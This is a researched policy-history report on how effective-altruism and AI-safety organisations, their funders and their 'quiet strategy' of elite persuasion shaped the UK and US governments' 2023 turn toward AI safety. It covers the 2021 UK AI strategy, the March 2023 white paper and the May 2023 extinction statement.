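# How pre-2023 elite networks shaped the 2023 government turn toward AI safety

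## What the quiet strategy was and what it had built by November 2022

Between March and November 2023, the governments of the United Kingdom and the United States made the risks of the most capable AI systems a policy priority. Britain set up a £100 million taskforce, hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded a state institute to test new models. President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the obvious explanation for this shift, which this report calls "the 2023 turn". A fairly small group of people had already worked on the same risks for more than a decade, and some of them advised or joined the two governments in 2023. Observers disagree about how much of the turn was their doing.

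These people worried most about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Before 2023 most of them tried to reduce it by persuading a few influential people, such as donors, officials, researchers and the heads of AI companies, and did little public campaigning. Journalists and activists now often call this an "inside game", as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* did in late 2025. This report calls it "the quiet strategy", although "strategy" slightly overstates how organised it was. The people and organisations involved ("the network") shared funders, employers or membership, but they had no single leadership, and no committee ever adopted a plan. Many of them adopted the same habits for similar reasons, which some wrote down.

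### Effective altruism

Much of the network came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape in Oxford around 2010, and its early members mostly asked which charities do the most for the world's poor. They also believed in comparing all causes impartially before choosing one, which left room to consider the risk that AI could cause human extinction. If people who might live in the future count, then extinction is far worse than the deaths of those alive at the time, and reducing even a modest chance of it can take priority over familiar causes.

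Much of the movement followed this reasoning. 80,000 Hours, its career-advice organisation, has ranked AI and existential risk as the world's most pressing problems since 2016, according to *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of ‘Doing Good’* (2023), a University of Antwerp discussion paper. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

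### Why they stayed quiet

Few people in the network expected the public to listen. In 2023, after the turn had begun, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place, asked in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared ...* why nobody had planned years earlier to win over a broader audience. One participant replied that for fifteen years the economy and health care had been orders of magnitude more salient to the average person than AI, with no sign that this would change suddenly. Another had expected the subject to go mainstream at some point, saw no good way to improve the public debate when it did, and chose a job at an AI company partly to advise the people who make important decisions. A third recalled that the community's thinkers had "very little faith in the wider info-sphere" and sometimes actively discouraged others from trying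 broad outreach.

Most of these recollections come from people who cannot be identified, and hindsight may have made them neater. But *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), written just after ChatGPT's release, reports the same attitudes. It collects reasons Grace had heard over many months for not trying to slow the technology. One was that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone any real fraction of humanity. Grace also quotes Steven Byrnes, who thought that regulation to slow research would fail because politicians, voters, lobbyists and businesses all like research, which creates jobs and cures diseases.

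The next worry was that even if the public listened, it would hear a distorted message. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared publicity to the party game in which a message gets garbled as players whisper it down a line. It rated channels on four points: how many ideas they can carry, how much nuance they allow, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether the speaker gets feedback and can adjust. A political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation or a conference of several days does well.

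Press coverage of "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating, served as a warning. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had set out the idea in a fifteen-page philosophy paper, and newspapers turned it into advice to join Wall Street and save the world. The Centre responded by paying less attention to the mass media and more to books, podcasts, academic credibility and meetings in person. Cotton-Barratt (2015) had already argued in *How valuable is movement growth?* that a movement that wants to avoid hostility may do well to improve people's opinion of it before making itself better known.

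Fidelity is a sensible measure if the aim is to recruit people who will carry on the research. It doesn't show how many supporters a law needs, and voters can support a law without being able to reproduce the argument for it. Grace makes this point about genetic engineering. Public dislike has held it back, though few of the people who dislike it know how it works.

Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) gave the fear of politics a more formal defence in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, also written for the Centre for Effective Altruism. They considered choices that are easier to make than to undo. Their main examples were allying the movement with a political party and letting it grow large. They defined a move's reversibility as the inverse of the direct cost of undoing it. An apolitical movement can easily become political, they reasoned, so it keeps most of the opportunities of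 both states, while a political movement will find it very hard to become apolitical again. This is a reason to wait when people don't know which state is better and they will learn something by waiting.

They added a short argument from probability. Suppose a movement has a recurring chance to take such a step, and the probability that it does so in any one period is always at least ε, where ε is greater than zero. The probability that it has still not taken the step after n periods is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. If ε is 5% a year, the chance of holding out for thirty years is at most about one in five. Most movements that can become large and political will therefore do so unless somebody works to prevent it.

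Schubert and Garfinkel did not rule out going public. They wrote that growth may be right, even though nobody can reverse it, if the expected value of being large is high enough. They also wrote that their whole argument loses force when the best opportunities are fleeting, and the spring of 2023 looks much like that case. The assumption that a movement can easily become political is also only partly true. A group can endorse a party in an afternoon, but winning over trade unions, churches and consumer organisations takes years, so those who waited gave up time to build that support.

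Both essays concern effective altruism as a whole, and neither sets out a policy for AI. The LessWrong thread and Grace's essay make it fairly safe to infer that people in AI safety reasoned the same way.

The last fear, specific to AI, was that a campaign to slow it could backfire by holding back the United States and the more careful companies, which would let reckless competitors win. Researchers at Oxford had modelled how a winner-takes-all contest can push competitors to put speed ahead of caution. Publicity carries a similar risk, since warning a government about AI's possible dangers also alerts it to AI's possible power. Many people in AI safety also had friends who built AI systems, and they valued those friendships partly because they hoped the friends would take safety seriously. Grace heard people describe public agitation as "defecting" against these friends.

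Critics inside the community later saw the quiet strategy as a pursuit of power. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the AI safety community as more inclined to seek power than most other advocacy groups. Its examples include raising a great deal of money, gaining influence inside governments and corporations, and favouring people who share its concern about AI when hiring and awarding grants.

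### A dissent from within

Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, published her essay on 22 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. She tentatively guessed that slowing AI was right, but did not claim to know. She complained that people who cheerfully spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence dismissed slowing AI as too ambitious without thinking about it. She listed technologies that societies have slowed out of caution or distaste, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering.

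Grace's treatment of the race argument is the most careful part. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes the other's ten. Building is always better: a player gets 9 instead of 0 if the other abstains, and −1 instead of −10 if the other builds. Grace then supposes that if either player builds, there is a probability p that everything is destroyed. A player who builds alone can then expect 9 − 20p, against 0 for abstaining, so restraint is better once p exceeds 45%. If the other side is building anyway, a player who also builds can expect −1 − 10p, against −10 for abstaining, so restraint is better only if p exceeds 90%. Grace works out the case of p = 50%, where each player wants to do whatever the other does. Talking to the other side is then very valuable, and racing is a mistake unless the other side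 races too.

She acknowledges that the numbers are made up. The exercise shows that whether "it's an arms race" depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. People who think doom is likely have the least reason to race. The argument's weakness is that the players may disagree about p. A company that puts it at 2% is still in the first game, whatever its critics believe, until somebody changes its mind.

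Grace was more hopeful about that task than her colleagues. She had talked about AI risk with taxi drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist, and found that most people needed little convincing. This evidence is anecdotal, as she more or less admits, though the survey evidence she had skimmed also suggested substantial public concern. But even she, who wanted to open the subject to the public, guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown.

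Opinion in the field has since moved closer to hers, at least on priorities. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, cites a survey from that February in which leaders in AI safety put advocacy, policy and governance first. The fear of partisanship also persists. Activists who spoke to Transformer wanted a mass movement and wanted "at all costs" to keep the subject from becoming partisan, as climate change has in the United States.

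### What the network had built in Britain

The oldest British organisation in the network was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. The money came from James Martin, a technology writer who gave the university more than £70 million that year, then its largest donation. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, says only a small portion of the gift went to the new institute.

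The fullest account of FHI's finances is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving researchers, who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created, provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for work on how insurers' shared catastrophe models might fail together. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. These sums total a little over £4 million in eleven years. In the early period, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director.

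Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, became a bestseller and led to much larger grants for FHI. In 2015 FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the first round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and the European Research Council later awarded €2 million for a project on precaution. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was more than three times the combined total that FHI had received from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors in its first eleven years. Much of it went unspent because Oxford's philosophy faculty limited hiring and then, in 2020, froze both hiring and fundraising. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic.

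Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its founders included Jaan Tallinn, who had made his fortune as a co-founder of Skype and whose Survival and Flourishing Fund has since supported the centre. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence started in 2016 and connected researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. The Leverhulme Trust, a long-established British research charity with no particular link to effective altruism, funded it with a £10 million grant.

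In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe started a programme on AI governance at FHI. It grew into the institute's largest team, presumably with much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. In 2021 it left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions, and it is now the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank on extreme risks from AI and biology, was the organisation closest to government and among the youngest. Former civil servants set it up in 2020. By June 2022 it had received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* entry. CLTR's annual report for 2022 also lists more than £1 million from a private foundation with broader social aims and $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation.

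These bodies overlapped heavily. In 2021 CLTR published *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Its eleven authors included Toby Ord of FHI, Haydn Belfield of CSER and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. A minister, the Paymaster General, mentioned it favourably in a speech. Eight FHI staff spoke to Parliament, by Sandberg's count, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government departments to advise on technology. Similar groups were funding fellows and think tanks in Washington, and parts of the network had close ties to the AI companies.

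The strategy was quiet only in the sense that the network had not organised the people who heard its warnings about existential risk from AI. Bostrom wrote a bestseller, Sandberg appeared constantly in the British media, and tabloids ran FHI's warnings under headlines about Skynet and doomsday. Sandberg says the institute liked to reach out to the public as well as to policymakers and entrepreneurs. But the network consisted of university centres and a think tank, with no members to mobilise, no local branches and no allies among the groups that usually press governments about technology, such as unions and consumer bodies.

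The community also had no list of demands ready. The participant in the LessWrong thread who had gone to work at an AI company had assumed that its requests would gradually grow bolder as more people came to agree. This person wrote that, if they had foreseen how suddenly opinion would change, they would have thought some "huge asks" should be ready in advance. But another participant, from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, had sensed in 2022 that the change was coming and had already moved much of his time from technical work to outreach.

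### November 2022

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by effective altruism's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. The FTX Foundation, which had become a major new source of money for work on AI risk, collapsed with it, badly damaging the network's funding. Some organisations promised to return the money they had already received. One was the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, which had received $1.25 million. The collapse left Open Philanthropy more dominant among the remaining donors.

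For people who worked through personal trust, the damage to their reputation may have mattered more than the lost grants. Participants in the 2023 LessWrong thread disagreed about how serious it was. One doubted that the public connected FTX with AI safety. Another thought that officials and journalists who dealt with the subject knew of the connection, and that it had seriously weakened the standing of the network's most powerful members, but that "the remaining credibility was enough to work with". The second view fits the events of the following year better, since governments went on to appoint and consult people from the network. It also means that those people were past the height of their influence when they entered 2023, with their best-known donor in disgrace and their oldest British institute unable to hire.

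| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 December 2022 | Grace publishes her essay on slowing down AI |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 29 March 2023 | The British government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
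| 24 April 2023 | The British government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million |
| 24 May 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| 7 June 2023 | Britain announces that it will host a summit on AI safety |
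| 18 June 2023 | The British government names the investor Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven American AI companies agree voluntary safety commitments with the White House |
| September 2023 | The Taskforce is by now called the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs his executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the summit at Bletchley Park and launches the AI Safety Institute |

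### Four tests of influence

The order of events in this list and the recurrence of the same names don't by themselves show that one event caused another. One participant in the LessWrong thread, with some pride, credited the success of 2023 to twenty years of groundwork. Hostile commentators have told much the same story but described it as capture. Four questions make such causal claims easier to check.

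1. Did the tie exist before ChatGPT? A job, grant, investment or collaboration counts only if somebody documented it and it began before 30 November 2022. After that date almost everyone in technology policy was meeting people from AI safety, so a later tie may be a result of the turn.
2. Is there documented contact between people in the network and those who took the decision? Minutes, an appointment or a published list of attendees will do. A shared acquaintance will not.
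3. Did the decision follow the network's ideas? It should contain something that the network had proposed and that others were not proposing. "AI needs oversight" is too general. A state body that tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities is specific enough.
4. Could something else explain it? The candidates include ChatGPT itself, the lobbying of AI companies, rivalry between countries, and a prime minister in search of a legacy.

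Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* shows how the tests can give different results. Sandberg records that Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted it in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. The book came out in 2020, long before ChatGPT, and the quotation proves that its ideas had reached Downing Street. But no decision on AI came with the speech, so the third test can't be applied. Historians of lobbying constantly meet this difficulty, because they can find records of access but have to infer influence from what officials would otherwise have done.

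## Britain's 2021 AI strategy and its March 2023 white paper

A statement in official policy, with actions attached, is better evidence of influence than a philosopher's book mentioned in a prime minister's speech. Britain made such a statement in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT's release, when ministers presented Parliament with the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). The ten-year plan mostly concerned growth, including skills, computing power, investment and help for businesses that wanted to adopt AI. Near the end, in a section on long-term safety, the government wrote that it took seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which it expected to change Britain and other countries in ways nobody could predict. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.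 It is non-aligned if it pursues aims that its makers did not intend.

The government gave AGI only one sentence and a few promises before moving on to risks that already existed, such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian states and attacks on infrastructure.

### What the government promised and what it did

Some of these promises dealt directly with long-term safety. Others, such as the planned white paper on regulation, mattered for safety because they would determine who was responsible for AI.

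| Promise in September 2021 | Deadline | Position at the end of March 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a white paper on regulating AI | Early 2022 | The government published a policy paper in July 2022 and the white paper on 29 March 2023 |
| Explain how the Ministry of Defence will adopt and use AI | Three months | The ministry published its principles and policy in June 2022 |
| Review how much computing power Britain needs for AI | Six months | A review took evidence in 2022, and ministers had announced £900 million for computing |
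| Set up horizon scanning to raise awareness of AI safety | Six months | The government was proposing a central horizon-scanning function for AI regulation |
| Coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety and risks across departments | None | The government was proposing a central function to assess AI risks |
| Work with security officials, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | Twelve months and beyond | The government had set no result by which to judge this |

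In July 2022 the government issued a progress report, *National AI Strategy – AI Action Plan*. Its introduction listed a strategy for AI in defence and an emerging approach to regulation among the government's achievements. Ministers generally published the documents they had promised, though often late, and the white paper took about a year longer than planned.

The promises on long-term safety are harder to assess, because officials can "coordinate processes" or "work with leading researchers" by holding a few meetings. In March 2023 ministers were still proposing central functions for horizon scanning and risk assessment, which suggests that strong teams had not been doing this work since the spring of 2022. This is only an inference, since the proposed functions were meant to support regulators, and a small team may have been at work elsewhere in Whitehall.

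### Where the wording came from

In its own account of who had helped, the government credited the AI Council, an advisory group with members from industry, universities and the public sector, with a central role in gathering evidence. The Council had called for a national strategy in January 2021 and later surveyed the field with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The government's account doesn't mention FHI, CSER or CLTR.

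The closest match among the network's own papers is *Three lines of defence*, which Toby Ord submitted as evidence to a parliamentary inquiry shortly before the government published its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy in March 2021. Ord proposed a new system for managing extreme risks, modelled on practice in industry. Eight small units inside departments would handle the daily work. A Deputy National Security Adviser, supported by ten civil servants, would hold the departments to account. An independent institute with a staff of 13 would audit the whole system. Ord estimated running costs of £4.12 million a year and a further £4.14 million for the initial changes, £8.26 million in total.

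One of the eight units would have dealt with AI. It was to have three civil servants, be based in the business department and cost about £260,000 a year. Ord suggested it might create an observatory to track progress in AI research, bring more technical experts into government, and offer free computing power to people working on AI safety and other socially useful projects.

The government's commitments of September 2021 resemble this list. It promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely, evaluate its own technical expertise and consider the value of research infrastructure. But the actions it announced did not include the risk unit, deputy adviser or institute that Ord had proposed.

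This overlap doesn't prove that anyone drafting the strategy had read Ord. The AI industry routinely asked for technical expertise and computing power, and the government wanted both for economic reasons. The phrase about non-aligned AGI is harder to explain this way. "Alignment" was still a specialist term in 2021, and few people outside the network and the AI companies are likely to have used it with officials. Some of those companies were in London, so officials could have picked up the term from either group.

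Whatever its effect, Ord's submission was the most practical example of the quiet strategy. He offered Parliament a plan with salaries worked out by civil service grade, and reported that about twenty experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies and that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million. He made the offer openly, in published evidence, but people might still understandably object to private donors helping to fund the state's risk management, especially when the donors and the proposed staff came from the same small community.

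Other possible inputs add less evidence than they first seem to. *Future Proof*, CLTR's report of June 2021, came out three months before the strategy and covered AI as well as biological risks. Its timing is consistent with influence, and a minister's praise for it documents contact with the government. But Ord co-wrote the report, so it and his evidence aren't independent sources. Ord's biography also lists the Prime Minister's Office among the bodies he has advised, but this establishes contact at most, and the biography gives no date or subject that would connect the advice with the strategy.

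The third is a joint statement that Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of CSER, issued after the strategy came out. They commended the government for recognising longer-term risks and welcomed its commitments on horizon scanning, progress monitoring, safety research and computing power. They asked ministers to fund these in the coming Spending Review and offered to help "however we can". They did not claim any part in drafting the strategy, so the statement isn't evidence that they wrote any of it. Their silence is also only weak evidence that they didn't, because people who work through personal trust may keep quiet about a success.

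In March 2019 Dominic Cummings published a blog post with "nuclear/AGI safety" in its title, and that July he became Boris Johnson's chief adviser. In January 2020 he posted an advertisement for unusual people to work in Downing Street, with a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, at the top. Later that year he set up a data team in No 10. So at least one person at the centre of government knew the argument about AGI long before September 2021.

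Cummings read and quoted Yudkowsky, but that doesn't make him part of the network in the way a job, grant or collaboration would. He left Downing Street in November 2020, ten months before the strategy appeared, and the Office for AI published it, not No 10. His data team may have made the government more receptive to technical advice, but that doesn't directly explain why the strategy included a sentence on AGI. If he did influence the strategy, at least some of the ideas reached him through public blogs rather than the controlled channels the network preferred.

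By the tests set out earlier, the network was in contact with Parliament and at least one minister, and its ideas resemble what the government adopted. The evidence lacks a record connecting its members with the drafters. The drafters had probably heard the argument from the network, directly or indirectly, but this inference rests mainly on their vocabulary.

### Four words in the white paper

The promised white paper, the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), came out on 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and a week after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Later that year, Laurie Clarke reported in Politico that the white paper had dealt with existential risks in only four words, "high impact, low probability". Her article linked the government's later alarm to people from effective altruism, and critics of the turn have since used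 it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, for example, cites the article in arguing that existential concerns have often eclipsed the harms that companies' control of AI is already causing.

Politico's count leaves out most of the relevant sentence. The government was describing a new central function that would monitor AI risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence or AI biosecurity risks". The function would identify, assess and rank risks. If no regulator's remit covered a serious risk, as is presumably the case for AGI, the function would suggest how to close the gap, for instance by changing a remit.

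The network's concerns also appear elsewhere in the white paper. The government called alignment an important area of research. It discussed foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. It suggested that one way to monitor language models was to measure the computing power used to train them, perhaps with a legal duty to report models over a certain size. It asked the public whether measuring computing power could help govern such models.

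The white paper's footnotes are probably the most useful evidence. Its discussion of computing power cites evidence that CLTR gave to a government review in 2022. Its discussion of monitoring AI cites a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Its discussion of alignment cites material from Anthropic and from Conjecture, a London AI safety company. These citations show that officials knew of the material, though not that it changed anybody's mind. No one can establish even that the officials behind the 2021 strategy knew of Ord's evidence.

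Politico was right, however, that the white paper gave existential risk little weight. It has 127 numbered paragraphs, and the word "existential" appears once, in a box. Its examples of harm, grouped under six headings, include deepfake pornography, biased lending and cyber attacks. None involves people losing control of an AI system. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in her foreword that the government did not intend to introduce new legislation at first. The government would not create a new AI regulator either, and it considered specific regulatory action on foundation models "premature". It planned to publish a draft register of AI risks a year or more later.

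The phrase "low probability" also shows that the government had listened selectively. Ord had told Parliament that extreme risks "are not low in their probability". His rough personal estimate was a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, higher than for any other risk he listed. The government accepted that the risk belonged on its list but treated it as remote. Monitoring the danger and letting the companies carry on is reasonable if officials think it remote, but hard to justify if they believe Ord's figure.

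The government first announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to the Integrated Review, about six weeks before committing £100 million to it. The white paper described the taskforce's job as building British capability and securing the benefits of the technology, and safety became its main focus only later.

### Access without political attention

By the spring of 2023, the network's concerns had appeared in official documents, but AI risk was not a priority for ministers. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh could ask for funding but had no way to put pressure on the government. Ministers could miss a deadline on long-term safety with almost no political damage, because few voters had heard of the promise and no large organisation was waiting for them to keep it.

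The sums give some idea of how much attention affects funding. The £100 million that the government announced in April 2023 would have funded Ord's proposed AI unit for more than 380 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because a taskforce that builds or tests models needs expensive computers, which Ord's unit of three civil servants would not have needed. But his entire system for managing extreme risks, which covered pandemics and the electricity grid as well as AI, would have cost less than £10 million a year.

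On a more favourable reading, the 2021 wording prepared officials for what came next, because a government that has already acknowledged a risk in writing doesn't have to start by deciding whether to take the subject seriously. Concern about AGI had also lasted through two changes of prime minister and the creation of a new technology department, which suggests that it had become established among officials and didn't depend on one politician's enthusiasm. By March 2023 they had a proposed risk function, a possible reporting rule and a taskforce that ministers could redirect. They also had researchers ready to help. In a response that CSER published, a researcher in a joint programme of the two Cambridge centres found the sentence on existential risk encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on the new functions.

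This reading is plausible, but the link to 2021 is weaker than the link to the white paper. When officials cited the National AI Strategy in 2023, they mentioned its aim of regulating effectively while supporting innovation but didn't repeat its sentence on AGI. The ideas about computing power and monitoring seem to have come from papers of 2021 and 2022, which ChatGPT had given officials a new reason to read. The strategy probably made those conversations easier to start, but it's hard to credit it with much more, because ministers who had the same warnings still chose to wait in March 2023.

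The consultation on the white paper ran until 21 June. In its response, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, CLTR praised the government for recognising that foundation models might need different rules. It added that a lot had happened in AI since March, including "heightened concern around societal-scale risks".

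## The extinction statement of May 2023

CLTR evidently took the phrase "societal-scale risks" from a statement that its chief executive, Angus Mercer, and its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, had just signed. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the statement on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories said that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI ought to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

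Mercer and Whittlestone were far from the best-known signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio topped the list, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio had both received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Because the names are public, the list is an unusually good way to check how many prominent supporters the network had won over before ChatGPT.

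### How the sentence came about

Fung (2023), in *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of 'extinction' risk*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, credited David Krueger with proposing the statement. Krueger, an assistant professor of computer science at Cambridge, joined the government's new AI institute later that year.

Krueger had worried about the subject for more than a decade. He later told Canada's parliament that he discovered deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, through Hinton's online lectures in 2012, and concluded that it might produce superintelligent machines within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Bengio, hoping that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but found that almost nobody had thought about it. He said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared for their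 careers if they raised it. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), a comment piece published in New Scientist that April, asked why more experts weren't speaking up. It opened with the White House press secretary laughing at a reporter's question about whether AI might kill everyone on Earth.

A researcher who privately worries about extinction, and expects colleagues to think less of anyone who admits it, has a reason to keep quiet. If many do so, each overestimates how isolated they are. A joint statement helps because several hundred people who sign on the same day share the embarrassment, and everyone else can see who agrees. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), the Center for AI Safety said it hoped, among other aims, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

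Hendrycks told the New York Times that the statement was short because the organisers didn't want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would dilute the message (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They hoped to unite experts who disagreed about which dangers were most serious and what to do about them, and a longer statement would have given some of them reasons not to sign.

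The organisers first showed the text to a few eminent AI researchers, including Hinton, who had left Google that month. It then reached several large AI companies, where some employees signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified each signatory by email or through personal contact. Anyone could fill in the form, which asked for a work email address, job title and affiliation, but the Center published only the names it considered prominent enough. Roose counted more than 350 signatories on the day of publication. A day later there were about 375, more than thirty of whom gave Google DeepMind as an employer.

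### Who paid for the Center

Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, had co-founded the Center in 2022, and the network's two largest donors paid for much of its early work. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it that year, according to a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reported that the payments arrived between May and September. In October 2023 FTX's new managers were still trying to trace the money and complained that the Center had refused to account for it voluntarily.

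Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety as FTX failed. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records a further $4.03 million grant in April 2023, a month before the statement. Open Philanthropy also gave $1.43 million for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and research prizes. With FTX's share, the total was about $17 million.

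Readers could not have learned of these funding ties from the signatory page. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune financed Open Philanthropy, signed as chief executive of the software company Asana, and Jaan Tallinn, another of the network's main donors, signed as a co-founder of Skype. Both descriptions were accurate, and Holden Karnofsky signed as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. But the Center presented the signatories as a coalition of experts without mentioning that one of them was its main backer.

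### The pause letter

In March, the Future of Life Institute had published a bolder open letter, which asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, described it as the letter signed by Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it at first, though few came from the leading AI companies. By the end of May it had more than 31,000 signatures, according to CIO Dive.

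Musk, Wozniak and the psychologist Gary Marcus signed the pause letter, but their names were not on the Center's page on 31 May. Marcus told a Senate hearing that he had signed the letter "spiritually not literally", and that he wasn't sure this particular kind of project needed to stop. Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed only the statement. Bengio signed both, as did Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, so rivalry between the two organisations probably doesn't explain why the lists differ.

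A better explanation is that a pause would have delayed OpenAI's next model and let competitors catch up, while the statement did not commit its signatories to anything. The statement also fitted what Altman was already saying in public. That month he had told senators that he favoured government regulation, and he and two colleagues had proposed an international body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

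He was less welcoming of specific regulation. That same month, he warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's planned AI law went too far, then withdrew the threat two days later. His signature is therefore weak evidence of what regulation his company would accept. Still, publicly comparing the risk from his own product to nuclear war made it harder for him to argue later that nobody needs to supervise it.

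Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. This slightly overstates the change because, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out, heads of AI laboratories had already endorsed the Asilomar Principles, guidelines that the Future of Life Institute drew up in 2017. In 2023 they brought the word "extinction" to the attention of the world's newspapers, at a time when people were using their products.

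The two documents also differed in who could sign them. The Future of Life Institute let anyone sign and collected tens of thousands of names. The Center accepted a few hundred and sorted them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Its statement was public and very successful, but it still relied on people with standing, as the quiet strategy had.

### Twenty signatories

If the network had spent years persuading scientists, the most prominent signatories should include many people it had funded, employed or worked with. To avoid choosing names to suit a conclusion, this section samples the fifteen individuals the Center highlighted in its press release and the five highest names on its signatory page that the release did not mention, twenty in all.

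Anyone who ran an AI company or held a senior post in one at the time goes into the company group, whatever other ties they had. The rest count as having a prior tie if they had a documented connection with the network before ChatGPT's release. The last group consists of people with no known tie, plus anyone who publicly changed their mind after the release, since any earlier tie had evidently not been enough to persuade them.

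| Group | Number | Signatories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | 9 | Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI); Dario Amodei (Anthropic); Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, David Silver and Ian Goodfellow (Google DeepMind); James Manyika and Marian Rogers Croak (Google) |
| Prior ties | 3 | Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Yi Zeng |
| Independent or late | 8 | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig, Andrew Barto, Martin Hellman, Kersti Kaljulaid, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xianyuan Zhan |

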